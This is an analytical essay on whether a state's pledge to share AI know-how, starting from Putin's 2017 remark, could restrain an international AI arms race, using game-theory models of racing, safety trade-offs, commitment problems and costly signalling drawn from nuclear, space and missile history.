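# Can a state's pledge to share its AI know-how restrain an arms race? The evidence from nuclear, space and missile-defence technology

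## What did Russia promise, and what can "sharing AI" mean?

A sharing pledge is a state's public promise to give other states part of a technology it has or expects to have. Governments have made such pledges about atomic energy, spaceflight and missile defence, often to their rivals. Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, made one about artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2017. The question is whether such a pledge gives a rival a reason to slow down.

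On 1 September, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin spoke at an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. Pupils across the country followed by satellite link, and the total audience was more than a million. He told them that AI was the future of all humankind and carried threats that are hard to foresee. Whoever led in it would be "the ruler of the world", in the translation of RT's *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world* (RT is a Russian state-funded broadcaster). He said he would not like to see anyone "monopolize" the field, and pledged that if Russia became a leader in AI, "we will share this know-how with entire world", in the same way that it shares its nuclear technologies today.

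### The wording

The English versions agree on the outline but differ on what Putin offered to share. RT has "know-how". *Putin* (2017), a dispatch from the American news agency Associated Press on the same day, also has "know-how", but in a slightly weaker paraphrase saying that Russia "would be ready to share" it. GantNews, an American news site, has "our technology". A text reprinted by a company blog, myTectra, and credited there to the Russian state agency TASS has "these technologies".

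Know-how is the knowledge needed to build a technology oneself, as distinct from the finished product. A state that teaches foreigners to design reactors shares know-how, whereas one that only sells them reactors shares nuclear technology in a loose sense. An argument that relies heavily on the word "know-how" relies on a translator's choice, because no official English text settles which of the two Putin meant. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) contains only his opening remarks, which do not mention AI.

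Reports of Putin's objection to monopoly also differ. Associated Press quoted him as calling it "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". GantNews has him warning against a monopoly held by any one "pair of hands", and the text credited to TASS has him warning against one held by "any particular country". Only the last version limits the objection to states, while the other two would also cover a company.

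None of the versions supports the claim, made by some outlets at the time, that Russia planned to take over the world with AI. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted these reports and presented the monopoly remark and the pledge together to show that Putin had said something else. Quartz took the monopoly remark as a sign that Russia would cooperate with other countries.

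### The form of the pledge

Putin promised to share Russia's AI know-how only if Russia came to lead in AI, which was a distant prospect in 2017. In *Russia Tries to Get Smart about Artificial Intelligence*, Dougherty and Jay (2018) called the United States and China the undisputed leaders and put the whole Russian market for AI and machine learning at under $12 million in 2017. The Pentagon, by their account, had budgeted roughly $7.4 billion in a year for AI and related fields such as big data and cloud computing. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures a national market and the other a military budget that covers more than AI, but the gap is wide enough to show that Putin was promising to share a lead that Russia was not close to having.

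He also named no item, no date and no recipient more specific than "the entire world". "This know-how" could cover anything from a textbook to the control software of a missile. The only specific part of the pledge is the comparison with nuclear technology, which narrows the offer considerably. Russia mostly shares civilian nuclear technology. It builds power stations for foreign customers and supplies them with fuel, usually for payment, but it does not share warhead designs. Putin expected the growth in demand to come largely from the Global South and East, according to World Nuclear News' *New nuclear financing models need to be developed, says Putin*. On that model, sharing AI would mean exporting civilian products to willing buyers while keeping military AI at home.

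Putin said one sentence about sharing AI and many about catching up, both in Yaroslavl and in a later speech. His opening remarks in Yaroslavl, the part the Kremlin published in English, were about competition. He told the pupils to do better than "our competitors all over the world" and tied new technical advances to Russia's ability to keep its sovereignty. In the version credited to TASS, he followed the pledge with a warning that Russia had to start work on AI at once or find itself last in line. Six months later, as Dougherty and Jay recount, he told the Russian parliament that countries that failed to ride the technological wave would drown.

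Putin continued to object to monopoly in AI. *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (TASS, 2019) reports him repeating that whoever held a monopoly in AI would rule the world. At a later conference in Moscow, he called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", according to the Associated Press. He may have understood in 2017 that a monopoly frightens everyone outside it, and offered sharing as a remedy. Or he may have objected to monopoly because Russia was unlikely to hold it. The pledge fits either reading, which makes it less reassuring.

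### Arms races, security dilemmas and dual-use technology

In an arms race, rivals build up military capability in response to each other, each fearing to fall behind. Two states that both spend more on AI because their hospitals and banks want it are not in an arms race, however fast the spending grows. Much of the money in AI is commercial, which makes the military race hard to distinguish from the wider growth in spending.

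Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe. Suppose state A trains an AI system to find and repair weaknesses in its own computer networks. State B cannot see how A uses the system, which could also find weaknesses in B's networks. B's planners assume the worst and build a similar system. A's planners notice, but they cannot tell what B's system is for either. Both states are now less secure than when they began, though neither wanted a conflict. A can try to break this cycle by pledging to share its AI know-how, to reassure B that it will not be left helpless if A develops the technology first.

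AI makes the dilemma worse because so much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Face recognition is an example, though states use it more often for policing and intelligence than for war. Dougherty and Jay visited NtechLab, a Moscow start-up with about 50 staff whose software compares a photograph with a database of faces. It can unlock a phone, find a missing person or tell a shop who its customers are, and police can also use it to pick out protesters in a crowd. In November 2017 the company won a face-recognition contest run by the Office of the US Director of National Intelligence, which suggests that American intelligence was interested in such software too. A state that promised to share only peaceful face recognition would have trouble saying what it was keeping back.

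### Four things a state can share

"Sharing AI" can refer to four different transfers, and they leave the recipient in very different positions.

| What the state shares | An example in AI | What the recipient can then do | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Training methods: how to prepare the data, the code, notes on what failed | Build its own model and later ones, if it has the chips and engineers | Its existing systems and whatever it learns next |
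| Finished systems | Open weights | Run and alter that model for as long as it likes | The methods that produced the model |
| Access | A hosted model that answers queries over the internet | Use the model on the supplier's terms | The model itself, a view of how customers use it, and the off switch |
| Benefits | A share of the revenue, or a medicine that AI helped to discover | Spend the money or treat the patients | Everything needed to build or run the technology |

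Open weights are a trained AI model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, published for anyone to download and run. Once another state has copied them, the supplier cannot take them back. A recipient with only the weights still does not know how to make a better model, but engineers can learn a fair amount by studying the model and can use its output to train others. Sharing a finished system can therefore also pass on some know-how.

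Access is a different kind of sharing, because the supplier still runs the system and can withdraw it. It may be the most useful kind for a third country with no AI industry. The drawback for a rival is dependence on the supplier. Putin raised this concern for Russia when he told a Moscow conference that "we cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin*. A government that thinks this way will treat an offer of access as another way for the supplier to put pressure on it.

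Benefit sharing gives other countries the gains from a technology without the means to build it. It can be generous, and it may answer the complaint that AI will make a few countries rich at everyone else's expense. But it has little or no effect on the military balance. A state could give away a tenth of its AI revenue every year and stay just as far ahead in weapons.

It is unclear from Putin's words which of the four he meant. Read literally, "know-how" would be the most far-reaching. The nuclear comparison suggests finished systems, with some training for their operators. A Russian government could also have sold subscriptions to a chatbot and considered the promise kept.

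### Two audiences

A sharing pledge has two audiences with different worries. The rival in the race fears what the pledging state could do to it with a lead. Third countries, which are not serious contenders, fear being left out or having to accept whatever terms the winner sets. "The entire world" includes both audiences, but the nuclear comparison points mainly to third countries.

A gift to third countries may not reassure a rival, because it does not narrow the gap between the two leading states. If state A is a year ahead of state B in military AI and gives forty other countries a model for reading X-rays, B still faces an opponent that is a year ahead. The gift may even add to B's worries. A would have engineers, customers and some political credit in forty countries that depend on its systems, and B may see a bloc forming around its rival. If the technology is dual-use, B also has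 to wonder which of the forty will put it to military use.

There are exceptions. If B mostly fears losing foreign markets, or one power supplying everybody, then terms that let third countries choose among suppliers could ease that fear. Open weights are a special case because A cannot stop B from downloading the model on the same day as everyone else. But B gets only the published model and cannot know what A has kept back.

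Putin's pledge did little for the rivals of 2017 on either count. The first problem was that it got little attention. RT, Associated Press and Meyer all put the line about ruling the world in their headlines and left the pledge out of them. *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took up the same line four days after the lesson. It said that security officials in the United States, China and elsewhere increasingly shared Putin's view. At a BBC event in January 2018, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was asked about the "ruler of the world" remark and said he was "very concerned" about Russian and Chinese military ambitions, according to Dougherty and Jay. This is thin evidence of what the American government thought, but it suggests that the remark about ruling the world spread further than the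 pledge.

The second problem is that the promise applied only if Russia won the race, and Russia was not the competitor the Pentagon worried about most. Dougherty and Jay describe China as steadily gaining on the United States. Because the promise did not bind China, an American planner could have believed Putin completely and still found no reason to cut a single programme.

### What restraint would look like

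To judge whether a pledge has slowed a race, an observer needs to know what slowing would look like. There are four signs to watch for:

- **Slower spending.** The rival cuts its military budget for the technology, or lets it grow less than planned.
- **Delayed deployment.** The rival has a working system and holds it back from its forces.
- **Accepted limits.** The rival agrees to a ceiling on the number, power or use of such systems.
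- **Inspection.** The rival lets outsiders check what it is doing.

Spending is the easiest evidence of restraint to follow, but also the easiest to misread. The Pentagon's $7.4 billion figure, for example, combines AI with big data and cloud computing, so it could rise while the military part of it fell. Delay is also ambiguous, because a general may postpone a weapon out of restraint or because it doesn't work. Accepted limits and inspection are better evidence, since the state gives up some freedom of action and other governments can see that it has.

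Even clear restraint would not prove that a pledge had caused it. States also slow down because money runs short, a line of research fails or a new government has other priorities. Conversely, a pledge can reduce spending even if the arms race continues. Suppose a rival spends $10 billion on military AI and plans to spend $13 billion next year. It hears a pledge that it half believes, and spends $12 billion instead. Its budget still grows by a fifth, but is $1 billion smaller than it would have been without the pledge. An observer who sees only the $12 billion will conclude that the pledge achieved nothing. Judging the pledge's effect requires a comparison with what the rival would have done otherwise, which nobody observes directly.

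Historians judge a pledge's effect indirectly, by looking for plans drawn up before the pledge and changed afterwards, and for minutes or memoirs in which officials give the pledge as a reason. Many such records are open for the atomic and space offers of the Cold War, but most are closed for AI, so claims about the effect of recent pledges have to rest on budgets, deployments and public statements, which are weaker evidence. Even so, anyone who says a pledge worked should be able to point to a decision that would have gone the other way without it, rather than assume a hidden effect whenever a race continues.

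## How would sharing change the incentive to race?

A state races because it expects to be much worse off if it loses than if it wins. A rival's promise to share narrows that gap if the state believes it. A hypothetical example shows how confident the state must be that the rival will keep its promise, and how the wrong kind of sharing can draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

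### A worked example

Suppose that states A and B both want to build a powerful AI system. B's government values winning at 100 and losing at 20. At its current pace, B has a 50% chance of winning. A crash programme would cost 10 on the same scale and raise that chance to 70%. Since the gap between winning and losing is 80, the extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. That is more than the programme's cost of 10, so B races.

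A now promises to share the gains if it wins. If A kept the promise, losing would be worth 60 to B instead of 20. B thinks A will keep it with probability q, so B values losing at 20 + 40q. The gap between winning and losing falls to 80 − 40q, and the crash programme gains B 0.2 × (80 − 40q) = 16 − 8q. B holds back only if this is less than 10, which requires B to think there is more than a 75% chance that A will keep its promise. Few rivals would be that confident on the basis of a speech.

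Even complete trust may not be enough to stop B from racing. If B were certain that A would keep its promise, it would still race unless losing was worth more than 50, because 0.2 × (100 − 50) = 10. A promise that raised the loser's payoff from 20 to 45 would be generous but would not change B's decision. The promise also fails if racing is effective enough. If the crash programme added 30 percentage points to B's chance of winning, B would gain 12 by racing, still above the threshold of 10, even if it fully believed a promise of 60.

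A faces a similar choice. If both states run crash programmes, their efforts cancel out and each expects 50 after paying for its programme, compared with 60 if neither races. But a state that holds back while the other races has only a 30% chance of winning and expects 44, so each races whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's pledge changes only B's incentives. If B believes A and holds back, A still has its old reasons to race, and its chance of winning rises to 70%. B may well suspect that A made the pledge for this reason.

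B would have less cause for suspicion if keeping the pledge meant a large loss for A. Suppose that sharing would take away more than 30 of the 100 that A gets from winning. If A meant to keep its pledge, it would gain less than 10 from its own crash programme and would have no reason to run one.

### Sharing the means

So far A has promised B part of the prize. Giving B the means of winning would change B's chances as well as its payoff. Suppose B is so far behind that a crash programme would add only 10 percentage points to its chance of winning. The gain is 0.1 × 80 = 8, so B stays out. If A then hands over enough know-how to make the contest even, the same programme adds 20 points and the gain rises to 16, so B enters the race.

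Putin's pledge could be either kind of offer, because he promised to share once Russia had become a leader in AI. Sharing would help countries that were behind to catch up if the race was still going on by then, or give them part of the winner's gains if it was over.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, set out the case that openness makes a race closer. He wrote about AI developers in general and used no formal model. By openness he mostly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up near the lead. In a close race, the leader can't pause without risking its position. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to install after the rest of the system works. A developer with a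 two-year lead could install it and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place to someone less careful. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or weaker.

Bostrom also saw an advantage in a close race, since no single developer is likely to monopolise AI. Putin warned of such a monopoly in Yaroslavl, and openness may be worth the risk for a state that fears monopoly more than accidents. Despite his objection, Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was plausibly beneficial, since neither does much to help a rival win.

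*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes a related result in a model of two competing states. If hostility between them is moderate, or the trailing state has limited capabilities, it holds off using a dangerous technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that helps it catch up may therefore remove its reason for caution.

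### Capability, safety and enmity

The crash programme in the example costs money. A state can also gain speed by skipping tests and safeguards, but then everyone shares the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work draws on, in which the competitors are "teams" that could be companies or countries.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it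 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

A pledge to share the prize lowers enmity (e) in the model because it raises the loser's payoff. If disaster is worth 0, the payoffs in the worked example imply that enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, assuming the rival fully believes the pledge.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The laggard's payoff is then about s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is better for the laggard whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, because this is the highest level that gives the laggard no reason to overtake.

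With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. A pledge that halved enmity would double safety to 0.5, while a transfer of know-how that halved the lead would cut safety to 0.125. A transfer that did both would leave the risk at 75%. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, but they do not weigh that benefit against the narrower lead.

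The value of a pledge also depends on what the teams know about each other. For two teams with capabilities of up to 0.6, the model's formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.8 (no pledge) | Enmity 0.4 (believed pledge) |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 63% | 25% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 71% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 75% | 52% |

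The race is safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. The pledge achieves least in the middle row, which is closest to a military race, where each state knows its own programme and keeps it secret. A team with capability x then chooses safety of x/(1 + e), so halving enmity (e) from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the denominator only from 1.8 to 1.4. The exact percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that a pledge can do much while both sides keep their programmes hidden.

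### What sharing reveals

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. How much a lead improves a state's chance of winning depends on a number called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50.

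More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a safeguard increases a state's chance of winning by more. Knowing a rival's capability can lower or raise the risk, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, secrecy becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6.

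Their result matters for sharing because a state that hands over its methods also shows how far it has got. A rival may give up if it learns that it is years behind, but speed up if it is only a few months behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 of these missiles, compared with its own 40.

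Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had really shown a large lead. This is hard to accept on the evidence they give. When the Soviet Union did demonstrate its technology by launching Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up. They attribute the difference to the smaller gap in satellites, which is possible, but an American official at the time could not have been sure whether the gap was large or small.

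Decisiveness also affects when states are willing to share. Early in the development of the atomic bomb, nobody knew how much uranium it would need, and physicists in several countries published their findings on nuclear fission. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, as success looked more likely. A state can easily pledge to share its know-how while no one knows which research will matter, but it has much more reason to keep that know-how secret once it knows how valuable it is.

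### Sharing on a condition

A leader can reduce the danger of arming a competitor by asking for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. The model runs over many periods, so each side can respond to the other's past actions. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard goes back to racing.

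That threat is why sharing technology can work when paying the laggard to stay out does not. A leader could stop paying once it had pulled far enough ahead, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard able to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain. The capability that made sharing dangerous in the worked example therefore also helps to enforce the agreement.

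When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win. If the laggard is very far behind, it poses so little threat that the leader would rather keep its discoveries. This is a problem for a pledge to "the entire world", which offers the same terms to a close rival and to countries with no AI programme.

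Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a different condition, in which teams help only competitors that follow safety precautions. The help can include exchanging knowledge or staff, and it slows down the team that gives it. Teams in the model copy whichever strategy has been doing well rather than calculate the best one. If ignoring safety makes a team 50% faster and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, teams drift towards ignoring safety even though everyone would be better off if they followed the precautions. Rewarding safe teams can correct this in several of the cases studied, and it also speeds up development. That is a good outcome if the aim is safe AI, but not if a government wants to slow a military race.

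### Racing under a shared risk of disaster

The risk of a disaster that would strike every competitor gives them all a reason to slow down, even if nobody shares anything. Several researchers published models of this in 2026, mostly about firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, instead models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything of economic value. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, how uncertain the technology is, how far apart the states are, and how much the winner gains over the loser.

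A promise to share the prize reduces the winner's advantage. In the model, a mutual pause is then stable even if the states expect a catastrophe to do less harm. Sharing capability instead narrows the gap between them, and the temptation to sprint is strongest when they are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues also find cases where the leader pauses but the laggard, seeing a small chance to overtake, races on. A leader that wants to pause therefore has its own reason to make second place more attractive.

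In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, after which they cannot restart. As the technology advances, so does the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Beyond a certain point, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past that point. If each learns of the other's stopping only after a very long delay, both may race until disaster strikes.

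They also vary trust, which they define as a firm's belief that its rival is rational and not the kind that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. A sharing pledge fits this model poorly because the rival needs to know whether the pledging firm will stop, and a promise to divide the gains doesn't settle that. Prompt detection, which outside inspectors might provide, addresses the problem more directly.

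*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is for them to keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

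In the model, a sharing arrangement that reduces the harm rivals do each other can make racing more attractive to both of them. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the firms start level at the safety threshold, they do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing together only if the danger is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Take α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and g = 0.5, with rates per year. The minimum danger is then 2% a year. An arrangement that lowered β to 0.02 would raise the minimum to 4%. At a constant danger of 3%, the firms would do better by keeping pace before the arrangement and by racing together after it. Fudenberg and Koh think both of their models may also apply to the United States and China, but they built them for firms that maximise profit.

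*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) seems to contradict Bostrom's conclusion. In its model, if three competing AI laboratories each published their findings on capability immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain commercially by hurrying. Each one's research would also advance all the others, so each laboratory would face the full danger that its own work added.

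The two arguments can both be right if the effect of sharing depends on how much is shared. In the worked example, a laggard's crash programme adds 10 percentage points to its chance of winning when it is far behind and 20 when the contest is even. If both sides had to hand over every discovery immediately, the programme would add nothing, and neither side would pay for one. Sharing some know-how can therefore make a race worse even if sharing all of it would end the race. Gan notes that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private, and that published findings reach foreign rivals. States would presumably hold back more than laboratories do.

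Gan's estimates of how much racing might add to the risk depend heavily on his assumptions. He assumes that the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He estimates that a common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopted the limit, the others would slow only partly and most of the benefit would be lost.

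### Objections

The worked example assumes that A can give B much of the value of winning, but some of that value may be impossible to divide. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Putin's remark about the "ruler of the world" and conclude that it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares of a pie. A can share medicines, revenue and software, but it cannot share first place. If the most A could share raised the loser's payoff only from 20 to 40, B would gain 12 by racing even if it fully believed A's pledge.

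A state could compensate its rival for accepting second place in an AI race, just as an heir who keeps a house that can't be divided can pay the other heir. But the rival would have no court to turn to if the winner didn't pay, as an heir would, so it would depend on the winner's goodwill.

The fear of domination makes this worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the prospect that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate all others. Their argument concerns the United States and China and does not use a formal model. If B fears conquest, the 20 in the example is much too high a value for losing to a state that breaks its promise. If that value is −80 instead, and the value if A honours the pledge stays at 60, racing gains B 36 − 28q, and B holds back only if q exceeds about 0.93. So the states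 with the most to fear from losing need the most trust before a pledge can restrain them, and they are the least likely to have it.

This fear may be exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They also cite writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and they stress that the winner might lose control of what it built. A government that took this danger seriously would value winning at less than 100, so it would have less reason to race, with or without a pledge to share. But governments act on their fears, and Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of domination could set off an intense security dilemma.

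The leader's objection to sharing is free-riding. If B receives A's discoveries for nothing, B can spend the money it saves on weapons, and A has less reason to pay for the next discovery. Bostrom traces the second point to an old argument in economics, that firms invest less in new ideas when they cannot keep the profits. Some free-riding is harmless, or even the purpose of the pledge, since A wants B to give up its own programme, but A loses out when B takes the know-how and continues to race.

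Bostrom gives several reasons why innovators keep investing even when others can copy them. They need to do original research to keep up with the field, they have a head start while others learn to use the idea, and they may own something that the idea makes more valuable. His example of the last is a mining company that invents a way to extract its own hard-to-reach ore. Computing power is the equivalent of the ore in AI. A state with most of the world's advanced chips could publish its training methods and still get more out of them than anyone else. Sharing them would risk little, but it would also give a rival without the chips little reason to stop racing.

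## What makes a promise to share believable?

In the worked example, B holds back only if it believes there is more than a 75% chance that A will keep its promise. B may doubt the promise because A could be lying, or because A could mean it today and still have good reason to break it after winning. Proof of A's honesty would remove only the first doubt.

### The commitment problem

A makes its promise during the race because it wants B not to run a crash programme. If B agrees and A wins, it is too late for B to start one, so A needs B's goodwill much less than before. A would still lose as much by sharing, and no court can enforce the promise, so A keeps its know-how to itself. B can foresee this, so it gives the promise little weight and races.

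A promise fails to persuade when its maker will have reason to break it later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) traces such problems to international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to enforce their agreements.

A state may be unable to make a believable promise to a rival even when the two understand each other perfectly. Fearon showed this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with a model in which a rising state, A, has a chance p₁ of winning a war against B now and a higher chance, p₂, from the next period on. A can offer B everything in dispute today, but it cannot commit itself not to use its greater strength later. B does better to attack at once if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight B gives to the next period relative to this one and c is B's cost of fighting. If δ is 0.9, a rise in A's chance of winning from 50%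 to 55% never gives B a reason to attack, but a rise from 40% to 70% does, even if the war costs B twice what is at stake in a single period.

Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared its growing military power, and Russia might have liked to calm them by promising restraint in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push Austria harder, because it could have done so at little risk. Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence.

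States that expect to deal with each other for years can often make believable promises, because breaking one would lose them later bargains. This works least well when the stakes are highest. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because the victim wouldn't be alive to retaliate. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate permanently would see itself in the same position.

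In Fearon's model, a rising state can reassure its rival by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, because it then has less of an advantage to exploit. European states that gained territory once did this by allowing their neighbours compensating gains. Handing over know-how during a race could work in the same way, but handing over a share of the revenue would not. A state that gives its rival AI training methods also risks having them used to extract further concessions. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more.

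### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that an insincere speaker can make as easily as a sincere one. If B slowed down whenever it heard a pledge, every state that wanted B to slow down would make one, and B would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves a similar result for states that announce which interests they would fight for.

He gives the example of July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders gave such warnings little weight because Russia would have issued them even if it meant to back down. The head of the German foreign office had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

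A promise that a state can make without giving anything up is weak evidence that the state is sincere. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is sincere. Out of 100 states in A's position, 30 would then be sincere and 70 would not. Suppose also that all 30 sincere states make the promise, and so do 90% of the others, which is 63. If A is one of these 93 states, the chance that it is sincere is 30/93, or about 32%, barely higher than before.

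Now suppose the promise requires A to hand over something valuable at the start, and only 10% of insincere states would do so. Then 30 sincere states and 7 insincere ones hand it over, and B's belief that A is sincere rises to 30/37, or about 81%. An act like this is called a costly signal because an insincere state would usually lose too much by imitating it.

The 81% is only slightly above the 75% that B needs in the worked example. If B started with only a 10% belief in A's sincerity, the same transfer would raise it to 53%. If what a state gives up by making the transfer also deterred half of the sincere states, a transfer would raise B's belief from 30% to only 68%. Even a sincere A might not deliver. If a sincere A would keep its word nine times in ten after winning, and an insincere A never would, B's belief that A will share falls from 81% to 73%, below the 75% it needs, and B races.

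Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs, which they bear at the outset whatever happens later, as when a state transfers technology early. Or they can tie their hands, arranging to suffer if they break their word, as when a president stakes his career on a public vow. In Fearon's model, no leader bluffs with either kind of signal, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands. He admitted that real leaders sometimes bluff, and treated this as a puzzle for the theory.

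Tying hands suits a promise well in principle, because it changes what A will want to do after it has won. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that the legal "right" to be sued allows companies to borrow, because a lender will trust a company that it can take to court. States have no simple equivalent, so they often rely on public opinion, by making statements that would embarrass them if they backed down.

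Public opinion, however, may do little to make a pledge to share believable. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, observed that voters tend to care more about whether their country carries out its threats than whether it keeps its promises of restraint. A president who refused to give a rival the country's best AI might well gain votes. An autocrat has less to fear from voters, though Myerson thinks a well-informed electorate can make a democracy's long-term commitments more credible than those of a small autocratic elite.

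Experiments give the theory some support. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both kinds of signal affected how they judged a foreign leader's resolve. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added two more kinds: costs that a state incurs in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In his experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. A state might use a reducible cost by depositing money abroad and recovering part of it with each delivery of technology. But resolve is willingness to fight, and evidence about how people judge it may not apply to how they judge generosity.

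Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that states can reassure each other by consistently speaking of cooperation in public. In their model, doing so puts a hostile state at a disadvantage if it has to hide its real policy. Putin's message was less consistent, since he made his pledge in a lesson largely about beating foreign competitors.

### Reassuring a distrustful rival

If state A gives up enough to convince state B, it may also put itself in danger, because an early transfer strengthens an enemy if B is hostile. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when two distrustful states can still reassure each other. The main condition is that trustworthy states are willing to take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A trustworthy state may then be able to reassure the other by taking a step that an untrustworthy state would find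 too risky. Kydd applied the model to the reassurance strategies of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War.

The difficulty with a sharing pledge is finding something that a sincere state would share but an insincere one would not. An old image-recognition model would be safe to give away, so an insincere state would share it too. Sharing the methods behind a state's best military system would be convincing, but even a sincere government might refuse to do it. If the rival could turn anything worth having into a weapon, there may be nothing suitable to share.

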